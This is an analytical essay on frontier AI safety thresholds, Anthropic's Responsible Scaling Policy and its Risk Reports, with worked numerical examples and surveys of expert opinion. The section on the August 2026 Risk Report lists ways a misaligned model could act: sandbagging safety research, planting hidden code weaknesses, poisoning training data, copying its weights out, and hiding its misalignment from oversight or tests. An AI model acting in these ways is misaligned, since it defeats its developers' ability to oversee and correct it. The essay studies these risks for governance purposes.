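Few people make this whole argument, but each part has supporters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats Anthropic's first RSP as a way of measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. On this reading, Anthropic combined test scores, red-teaming results and the circumstances of deployment into one AI Safety Level. The levels are ordinal, meaning they rank models without showing how far apart the models are.

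Other researchers object that most thresholds describe what a model can do, which only partly determines how much harm it is likely to cause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed existing thresholds for cyberattacks and found that many relied only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that risk thresholds are better in principle, but recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk is hard to estimate.

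In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky complains that under the old RSP, staff writing a Risk Report would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the requirements. He wants the report simply to describe the risk, whatever it is.

### An example with two models

A label can leave out differences in risk, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that model A has a certain dangerous capability, and a 45% chance that model B has it. Suppose also that a model with this capability and only ordinary safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Model A's yearly risk is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, and model B's is 45% of 1%, or 0.45%.

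The company counts a model as over the threshold if the model is more likely than not to have the capability. Models A and B are therefore both labeled "below the threshold", although B is nine times as dangerous as A. A third model, C, has a 55% chance of having the capability, so it is labeled "over the threshold", although it is only about 1.2 times as dangerous as B.

Suppose the company is cautious and gives B stricter safeguards anyway, which remove 90% of the risk. B's yearly risk falls to 0.045%, slightly less than A's. But B now has the higher safety level, so anyone who reads the level as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that B is more dangerous than A.

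| Model | Chance of having the capability | Safeguards | Yearly risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Ordinary | 0.05% | Below the threshold |
| B | 45% | Ordinary | 0.45% | Below the threshold |
| C | 55% | Ordinary | 0.55% | Above the threshold |
| B | 45% | Stricter | 0.045% | Below the threshold, with a higher safety level |

The "more likely than not" rule exaggerates this problem. RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. If that meant getting the chance below 10%, for example, B would have needed the stricter safeguards from the start. But the problem would remain, because a 10% cutoff would still give models with a 1% and a 9% chance the same label and separate models with a 9% and an 11% chance.

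Compression also may not harm the decision, because the company must either add the safeguards or not, however detailed the assessment is. The label becomes a problem when people use it for other purposes, such as judging the combined risk from several companies. If ten companies each release a model like A, all ten models are "below the threshold", but together they carry a yearly risk of about 0.5%, more than B does alone. Kasirzadeh warns of this kind of collective risk. Adding up the individual risks would miss part of it, since attackers can combine several models to do things that none of them would do separately.

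Engineers have the same difficulty with risk matrices, which rate a hazard by combining a band for likelihood with a band for severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example with two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce leak would count as negligible in severity and be rated a medium risk, while the 10-pound leak would be rated high. But the one-ounce leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the 10-pound leak.

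The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls the risk matrix "a coarse tool". It explains that neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of ten in likelihood and another ten in severity, or 100 in all.

However, the numbers in the example are much less certain than they look. Model B with stricter safeguards is safer than A only if the safeguards remove more than about 89% of the risk, and nobody can measure a safeguard against bioterrorism that precisely. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, even an optimist about testing claimed only that evaluators could probably tell when the risk of an existential catastrophe began to exceed 1%, and thought 0.1% might be harder. If that is roughly the limit of what tests can detect, a company could not reliably tell A's 0.05% from B's 0.45%.

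The comparison between A and B with ordinary safeguards is more reliable. If testers were wrong about the 1% by a factor of ten, B would still be nine times as dangerous as A, because the error affects both models equally. A company that can't say how dangerous its models are may still be able to say which is more dangerous and by roughly how much, and a pass/fail label omits this.

### Problems of measurement

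Kasirzadeh judges Anthropic's levels by two standards from the social sciences. A measure is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different people applying it get the same result.

In the two-model example, the level goes up while the risk goes down, so the level is not a valid measure of risk. This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's first RSP, which Kasirzadeh analysed, than to later versions. Since version 2.0, the levels have described only the safeguards, and applying a high level of protection to a model that may not need it is not a mistake.

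Reliability is still a problem. When Anthropic and METR assessed the July models against the AI research threshold in 2026, they disagreed about the label even though they agreed about the danger, which is a strong example of what the critics object to.

Three of Kasirzadeh's other criticisms also bear on the use of labels:

- Nobody had justified the numbers. The first RSP gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, without explaining why those figures were the right ones. A company could argue for a higher death toll in order to put its model on a lower level.
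- The top of the scale was open, which could encourage people to put off difficult safety measures while feeling that a plan existed.
- Nothing made developers answer for a level that was too low. If a company misclassified a dangerous model as safe, it would then release the model with inadequate safeguards.

Anthropic no longer puts a number on catastrophic risk, which removes a figure that could be manipulated but also leaves outsiders without one to hold the company to.

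Kasirzadeh suggests larger safety buffers and more conservative thresholds at the higher levels, not more freedom for companies. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe. These changes would make the levels stricter, but the levels would still be just as coarse.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's account of working under the old RSP is the best evidence that labels can affect judgement. The policy had two higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting the use of the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

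Declaring that a model had crossed either line could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky also expected the public to gain little, because the evidence would probably have fallen in the zone of ambiguity and given other companies and governments no compelling reason to follow. He writes that there seemed to be an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

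He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. In a later comment, he explained that he meant the kind of psychological pressure people feel when they don't want to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

His report of the pressure is fairly credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports the changes he had spent a year advocating. His assurance about the results is less credible, because people who reason their way to a convenient conclusion usually find it reasonable, so someone in his position might not notice a distorted judgment.

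Outside evidence doesn't settle the matter either. METR's criticism of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned the lower threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have placed little burden on the company, so the case is a poor test of what happens when the burden is large.

The May 2025 decision on biology fits Karnofsky's account better. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, so treating Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous meant extra work and some annoyed customers, but no pause. The company was uncertain and chose caution. This suggests that much of the distortion came from the consequences attached to the label, and that a label with manageable consequences may cause little distortion.

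Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" required. Some thought it was supposed to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, one of the measures it had worked on hardest. People who agreed that the company needed "ASL-3 security" could therefore have quite different ideas of how much work remained.

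### A missing step is enough for "not crossed"

The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes a bias that can arise without pressure. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers the whole process from design to use. Nobody can ethically test that whole process, so testers have to rely on substitutes.

The company needs evidence about every stage to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude that the model has not by pointing to a single stage that is missing or uncertain.

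Suppose the process has five stages, and testers are 80% sure that the model can help enough with each one. If the stages are independent, the chance that it can help enough with all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The company could truthfully report that it has not shown that the model can help enough with the whole process, but readers who saw only "not crossed" would not know that the testers' estimates put the chance at about one in three.

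In the post's real example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and added protections against both. So the label did not stop the company from acting on evidence that fell short of the threshold. The post's concern is that the extra protections were at Anthropic's discretion, and that another company, or Anthropic in a worse year, might acknowledge the same evidence and do nothing.

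It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each warning level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish a task, or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would decide beforehand which results call for stronger protections. Partial evidence would then favour caution, and anyone who wanted to delay those protections would have to explain why.

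One response to the objection is to accept that thresholds are too coarse and add more of them. Experts seem to support this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that there should be multiple tiers of capability thresholds scored 0.90 on average.

Additional levels would separate A from B in the example above, but they would also give people more boundaries to argue about. A company reluctant to cross a threshold that triggers demanding requirements might be just as reluctant to cross the last threshold before it, even if that one requires little.

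### The case for simple lines

The main argument for a simple threshold is that the company sets it before knowing which models will exceed it. Suppose a company has finished model B and badly wants to release it. If it decided last year that any model with more than a 10% chance of having the capability needs stricter safeguards, its staff must either add those safeguards or defend an estimate below 10%. Without that rule, they could accept the 45% estimate and argue that a yearly risk of 0.45% is tolerable given how many people the model will help.

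Koessler and colleagues also argue that limits on risk, set in advance, may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But they share Karnofsky's concern that a fixed limit gives a company an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates.

Replacing the label with a number would not solve this, because staff who felt pressure to write "below the threshold" would feel similar pressure to write 5% instead of 45%, as long as something important depended on it. The number might be easier to distort. Testers can check whether a model completes a task, while an estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. This is a large part of why Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for most decisions. They suggest that companies first decide how much risk they will accept, then use that to help set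 the capability threshold.

Thresholds can also take more account of safeguards than they do in the example. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes one kind of threshold that marks when a model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. A second kind determines whether a model past that point, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. Under this scheme, model B would get two results, and the second would reflect the 90% reduction. The Forum values this structure because it gives developers concrete triggers for stronger protection.

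### Whether outsiders can check

Defenders of thresholds also argue that outsiders can verify them. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed more strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds than with any of the other 97 statements.

| Statement | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
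| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| The limits of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
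| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The survey offers some support to both sides. The experts distrusted companies' judgement, which favours fixed thresholds, but they also doubted the tests and wanted thresholds to reflect uncertainty, which a pass/fail label doesn't do by itself. The survey dates from autumn 2024 and included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they were.

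Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, or to compare what each company requires. They propose common thresholds. Those for cyber and biological misuse would be based on expected harm, and those for AI research on the observed rate of progress.

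The cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected vary a lot in wording. One of the criteria from Magic, an AI coding company, is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. An outsider could roughly test the part about vulnerabilities by comparing the cost of finding them with and without the model. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill, Amazon to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Google DeepMind to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model met any of these three thresholds. Thresholds worded this way are as coarse as any pass/fail label but lack much of the clarity that is supposed to make up for it.

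A company can game even a precise test by training its models or adjusting its methods until it gets the result it wants. The participant in the 2023 dialogue who was optimistic about testing later came to think that companies were unlikely to end up with tests that were both fixed in advance and hard to game. This participant thought it would be harder to cheat on a promise about procedure, such as a promise that a named third party will review all the evidence and publicly state how high the risk is.

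Written thresholds are also useful even when outsiders cannot see the evidence. The same participant wanted companies to write down when they would stop making their models more powerful, partly because this makes it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle. An engineer who believes the company is being careless can make that case much more easily by pointing to a rule and a test result.

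### Lines and large organisations

A short label also helps a big company coordinate. Most of the people whose work affects a safeguard will never read a long risk assessment, and many have other priorities and their own views of what is dangerous. "We need to meet the ASL-3 standard" gave Anthropic's staff a common goal that they knew the leadership supported. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people in many departments to coordinate the work, and anyone whose decision endangered the goal could expect questions. Karnofsky, who dislikes much of what the old thresholds did, still thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP.

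When Anthropic tried to prepare for the next level, ASL-4, the urgency had gone because the goals were daunting and abstract. Staff felt they could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its letter and neglect its spirit.

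The label's brevity is therefore less of a problem than its unclear meaning. "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" were equally short, but staff knew roughly what to build for ASL-3 deployment. The ASL-3 label also gave security work momentum, but the lack of an agreed definition caused confusion and hindered the work.

### aysja's reply

Karnofsky took the pressure on Anthropic's judgement as a reason to loosen the policy. The forum user aysja disagreed in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that if the prospect of a costly pause created pressure to misrepresent the risk, that should call into question whether Anthropic can govern itself at all. Aysja thought it would be odd to respond by letting the company commit to less.

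aysja accepted that staff have little reason to pretend a model is safe if calling it dangerous no longer forces a pause. But the conflict between commercial success and safety would remain, and would grow as models became more powerful. Without the commitment, Anthropic would be free to release a model that it openly considered dangerous. aysja made a similar point about measurement. If nobody can tell how dangerous the models are, then no company can know that it is acting safely, and this seemed a strange time to abandon red lines.

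Karnofsky answered that people in all sorts of institutions feel this kind of pressure, and that it does not show a failure of governance. He also argued that a stricter commitment is not always less reckless, since it may require a company to do something that makes the world no safer.

aysja is right that loosening the rule leaves one source of bias in place. Under the old RSP, staff had two reasons to find a model safe: the policy would punish them for finding otherwise, and the company wanted to sell the model. Version 3.0 removed most of the first reason and none of the second. It also moved the point at which discretion matters most. Staff used to need it when deciding whether a model had crossed the line, and now Anthropic's leaders need it when deciding what to do about a model that has.

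Karnofsky is right that a strict rule protects nobody if the company avoids triggering it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten models cross a dangerous threshold. Under a strict rule, the company admits four of the crossings and pauses each time, but releases the other six models with a false label. Under a loose rule, it admits all ten crossings but pauses only once. The strict rule prevents three more dangerous releases, while the loose rule gives the public an honest account of six more models. If the company would never admit a crossing under the strict rule, the loose rule is better in both respects.

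The disagreement depends heavily on whether a company would stop because its own policy required it to. Karnofsky does not believe any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. aysja thought the promise to pause was meaningful and that many people had relied on it when making career decisions.

Events since then slightly support Karnofsky's view on honesty. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold for automated AI research, at a time when doing so did not require it to pause. This is what one would expect if candour is easier when it has milder consequences. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal by then, and a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it omits from a securities filing. The announcement also doesn't show whether Anthropic would be as willing to hold back a profitable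 model.

Both of them might be better served if an independent judge decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the judge would not share Anthropic's reasons for wanting a particular answer. Karnofsky agrees that the world cannot leave these decisions to the companies. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured having accredited third parties verify whether a system exceeds a threshold, giving the idea an average score of 1.28. Respondents from industry were less enthusiastic about companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, scoring this 0.5 compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

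## Risk estimates, safety arguments and risk reports as finer-grained alternatives

Even an independent judge would find very little to dispute in a statement that a model is "below the threshold". Some researchers therefore want companies to set a limit on the risk itself, while others want a written argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain such arguments.

### Starting from a tolerable risk

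A risk threshold is the highest probability that a company or regulator will accept for a harm of a given severity. US aviation guidance, for example, allows at most one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples in 2024 and found no AI company with a clear limit of this kind.

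They would have a company use the limit mainly to set its capability thresholds, in four steps:

1. Decide which harms to consider and how much risk of each is tolerable.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the paths from the AI system to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit. These become the capability thresholds.
4. Use it again to find safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

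As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company will accept 0.001 additional successful biological attacks a year, or one every thousand years. It estimates that ten groups attempt an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Its model can then add at most 10 in 100,000 to each group's chance, so a model reaches the capability threshold if it raises that chance to 11 in 100,000. With safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk, the company could release a model that would otherwise raise the chance to 101 in 100,000.

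The threshold depends heavily on a guess about how many groups will try. If the true number is 100 instead of ten, the threshold falls to 2 in 100,000, and a model that doubled a group's chances would reach it. The staff would also have to decide what test score corresponds to a chance of 11 in 100,000. But they would at least have written down their guess about the number of attackers, and Anthropic's weapons thresholds don't include one.

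Koessler and colleagues also argue that a company measuring all its risks on one scale could notice if it was spending ten times as much to remove a given amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity. They add that a limit on risk leaves open which safeguards to use, so the company isn't stuck with one it chose before anyone knew what worked.

Besides estimating the risk, somebody has to decide how to weigh expected deaths against a model's benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. These decisions are especially hard for a general-purpose technology, since the same model may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these decisions, and they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

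Risk thresholds partly answer the complaint about compressed reasoning, because a company would have to say how much danger its capability threshold allows. They do much less to fix narrow categories, since the company still chooses which harms to consider. It could calculate a precise limit for bioterrorism and have no limit for a harm it left out.

### The risk-management critics

Some critics think the policies should have started by setting how much risk is tolerable. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, argued this in an October 2023 post, calling the policies "risk management done wrong". Campos said they skipped basic steps, such as stating what probability of catastrophe the company would accept, and were misleadingly reassuring about the dangers.

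The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, later published a similar critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which gives only the views of its authors, Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They reviewed five companies' policies, the latest from March 2025, and object that the companies identify risks one at a time and never estimate the total. They want a company to estimate its chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, of failing to detect one, and of having no adequate safeguard. They say it should stop when the total risk exceeds the expected benefits.

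Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its RSP, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. But it left persuasion out of the RSP's commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk may still be large, and that Anthropic could justify the omission only by showing that the risk was small.

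They also find the wording overconfident. Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose" risks of severe harm, when it can only know which models it has *assessed* to pose them. The difference matters because a test can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer whose policy treats test results as facts has no reason to plan for that.

Collman and colleagues accept that a numerical estimate of the risk from unknown dangers might be a guess, but they would rather have a guess that people can criticise than an unstated assumption that the risk is small enough. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They also cite the oil industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to document risks that the organisation did not expect.

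An AI company could begin more modestly by counting the serious incidents that involved something its risk assessments had not considered. If there were several last year, it should expect more. The count wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, since even a hundred small incidents may be weak evidence about a very large one, but it would be better evidence of how much the assessments miss than the staff's confidence in their own list of risks.

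*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted risk-management criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

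| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. A company can appoint a risk officer fairly quickly, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

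Two of the weakest areas match the two complaints about coarseness. Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for dealing with a loss of control also had very little substance, and mostly described research they hoped to do.

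Stelling and colleagues graded what the policies contained, which may differ from what the companies did, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic manages 34% of its risks. A company that tested its models carefully but wrote little about it would have scored badly. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. The study came out before version 3.0 of the RSP, so it doesn't cover the policy that introduced Risk Reports.

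### How a safety argument works

A safety argument, or safety case, divides the statement "this model is safe enough" into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. A simplified argument about novices and biological weapons might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Novices can't consistently get dangerous help from the model | Experts tried to jailbreak it and failed | The experts tried at least as hard as real attackers would |
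| Novices can't get an unguarded copy | Outside testers failed to steal the weights | The testers used the methods that real thieves would use |
| The safeguards run wherever outsiders can use the model | An inventory of every product and platform | The inventory is complete |

If an assumption turns out to be false, a reader can see which part of the argument fails. For instance, the gap in Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' chats would invalidate only the last of the three claims in the table, whereas the "ASL-3" label stayed the same throughout.

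Stelling and colleagues describe three common types of safety argument for AI:

- An inability argument holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing.
- A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could.
- An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to try.

Rule-out tests support only inability arguments. Once models began to pass these tests, companies had to rely more on arguments about control and alignment, which need different evidence. A biology test, for example, can't show that a classifier works, let alone that a model would refuse to sabotage its developer.

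Anthropic practised writing an alignment argument before its policy required one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued that its assessment would hold for future models within a specified scope. With such an argument, a company can avoid repeating the full assessment for each small update, as long as someone checks that the new model falls within the scope.

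Safety arguments answer the complaint about compression well, because the whole document consists of the reasoning. They help with the problem of narrow categories only if the company has to argue that it has left out nothing important. Even then, it may have little evidence except that its staff looked hard.

### Inside the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic devotes a long chapter of its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, to misalignment in high-stakes settings. The chapter mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable internal "Model 2", as they stood on July 15. It begins with eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely:

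- The model could quietly put less effort into safety research in general, or deliberately undermine particular projects.
- It could plant hidden weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models, or poison their training data.
- It could copy its own weights and run elsewhere, or keep running undetected inside Anthropic.
- It could undermine research at other major AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

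Eight main claims follow, most of them with a likelihood or a level of risk in words.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
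| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some.

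For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic in effect multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would do and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop that harm. It rates each resulting risk as low, but for different reasons. Known misalignment does exist, so Anthropic argues that the harm would be small and that it would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is much less confident that it could stop pervasive misalignment, and argues mainly that this kind is very unlikely to exist.

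A single level would hide this difference, which matters for deciding what to do next. Better safeguards inside the company would reduce the risk from both kinds, but they would help most where Anthropic is least confident in its current safeguards. Better tests for hidden misalignment would do more to show whether "very unlikely" is right.

### How much depends on one claim

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of how the current models behave each lead it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Its analysis of the training it actually used and its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models each lead it to judge it "somewhat unlikely". The models in those experiments misbehaved in ways that were easy to notice, but Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after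 the Hugging Face breach.

The four reasons make a weaker case than they would if they were independent, because two of them rely on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the company would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and its assessment of the current models depends on their being unable to hide such misalignment.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. The evidence would reduce this to 1% if the model could not hide misalignment, but would leave it at 20% if the model could. If there is a 10% chance that the model could, the overall chance of misalignment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. That is almost three times the 1% that the researcher would get by assuming that the model could not hide misalignment.

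Anthropic acknowledges the weakness in the first of the chapter's four stated limitations, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The others are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

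When Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk to low, it said its arguments would probably still support "very low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Choosing the higher rating was sensible after a summer of unpleasant surprises, but it means the arguments did not determine the rating. A company could just as easily choose a lower rating than its arguments support.

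### What the detail missed

The claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient directly addresses the complaint about narrow categories, but it is one of the weaker parts of the chapter. Anthropic largely argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment might cause a catastrophe and that these eight pathways cover what it could think of. Readers can now see and challenge the assumption that the eight pathways are enough, which is an improvement, but this does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

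In a post summarised in PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread*, Alex Mallen argues that companies commonly rely on alignment tests done before deployment, although a model that starts out largely benign could develop widespread dangerous motivations during use. If so, even accurate test results could be out of date a few months later.

The February report did not treat the platforms on which contractors rate Claude's answers as a source of risk, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). An internal setting had disabled both the classifiers' blocking and the logging on those platforms, so ordinary monitoring could not have caught the problem. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and Anthropic found no clear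 malicious use.

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. It also wrote that finding one problem made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. Collman and colleagues had asked for this kind of reasoning, although Anthropic did not quantify it.

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and published the model's review of the report. The review described the report as mostly candid, but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. The praise is weak evidence of the report's candor, since a misaligned model would have reason to approve a report that called it safe. The objections are more useful because people with access to the same documents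 can check them.

### Harder to check, easier to bend

A long argument can be slightly too optimistic at many steps. Suppose a company multiplies five probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and each is 30% lower than it should be. The final estimate will be about a sixth of the true figure, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, although no single step looks outrageous. Staff who want to release a model can underestimate its risk in this way without writing anything they know to be false.

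Since people may disagree about whether an argument is strong, it is also harder to tell when a company has broken its commitments. This could matter in court, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Mowshowitz made this complaint about version 3.0 of the RSP as a whole. Because the policy relies on flexibility and strong arguments, and Anthropic can change it at any time, he concluded that "the central principle is trust". He read it as a plan of action with few real commitments, and counted the Risk Reports among the few that mattered. Because of the lower starting standard that GovAI noted, Anthropic can also describe a high danger in a Risk Report without being obliged to reduce it.

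Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but after reading the August report he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to. He assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't verify from the report.

Outside reviewers can verify some of a risk report. METR (2026) found the February report's evidence on automated research inadequate but accepted the "very low" rating, because METR's own tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. Reviewers can judge the evidence and the conclusion separately like this only when a company publishes its reasoning. METR also recommended a larger staff survey with better questions, and more evidence that would give early warning of progress.

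METR's review came out in May, about three months after the report. For the August report, METR published its review of the same subject on November 5, almost four months after the report's coverage ended. Reviews this slow can improve the next report, but they come too late to affect the release of the models they cover.

### Who reviews the reports

In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic said it would "work towards" comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports. Mowshowitz noted after the August report that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review but had not done so. The reviews that took place were on quite different terms.

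One of them covered the misalignment chapter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

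| Chapter | Reviewer | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Jurkovic and colleagues | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
| Automated research | METR | Private version and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigation | Has to approve publication |

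In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, with company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

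This access puts METR in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The dispute is hard to avoid because information about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the risk.

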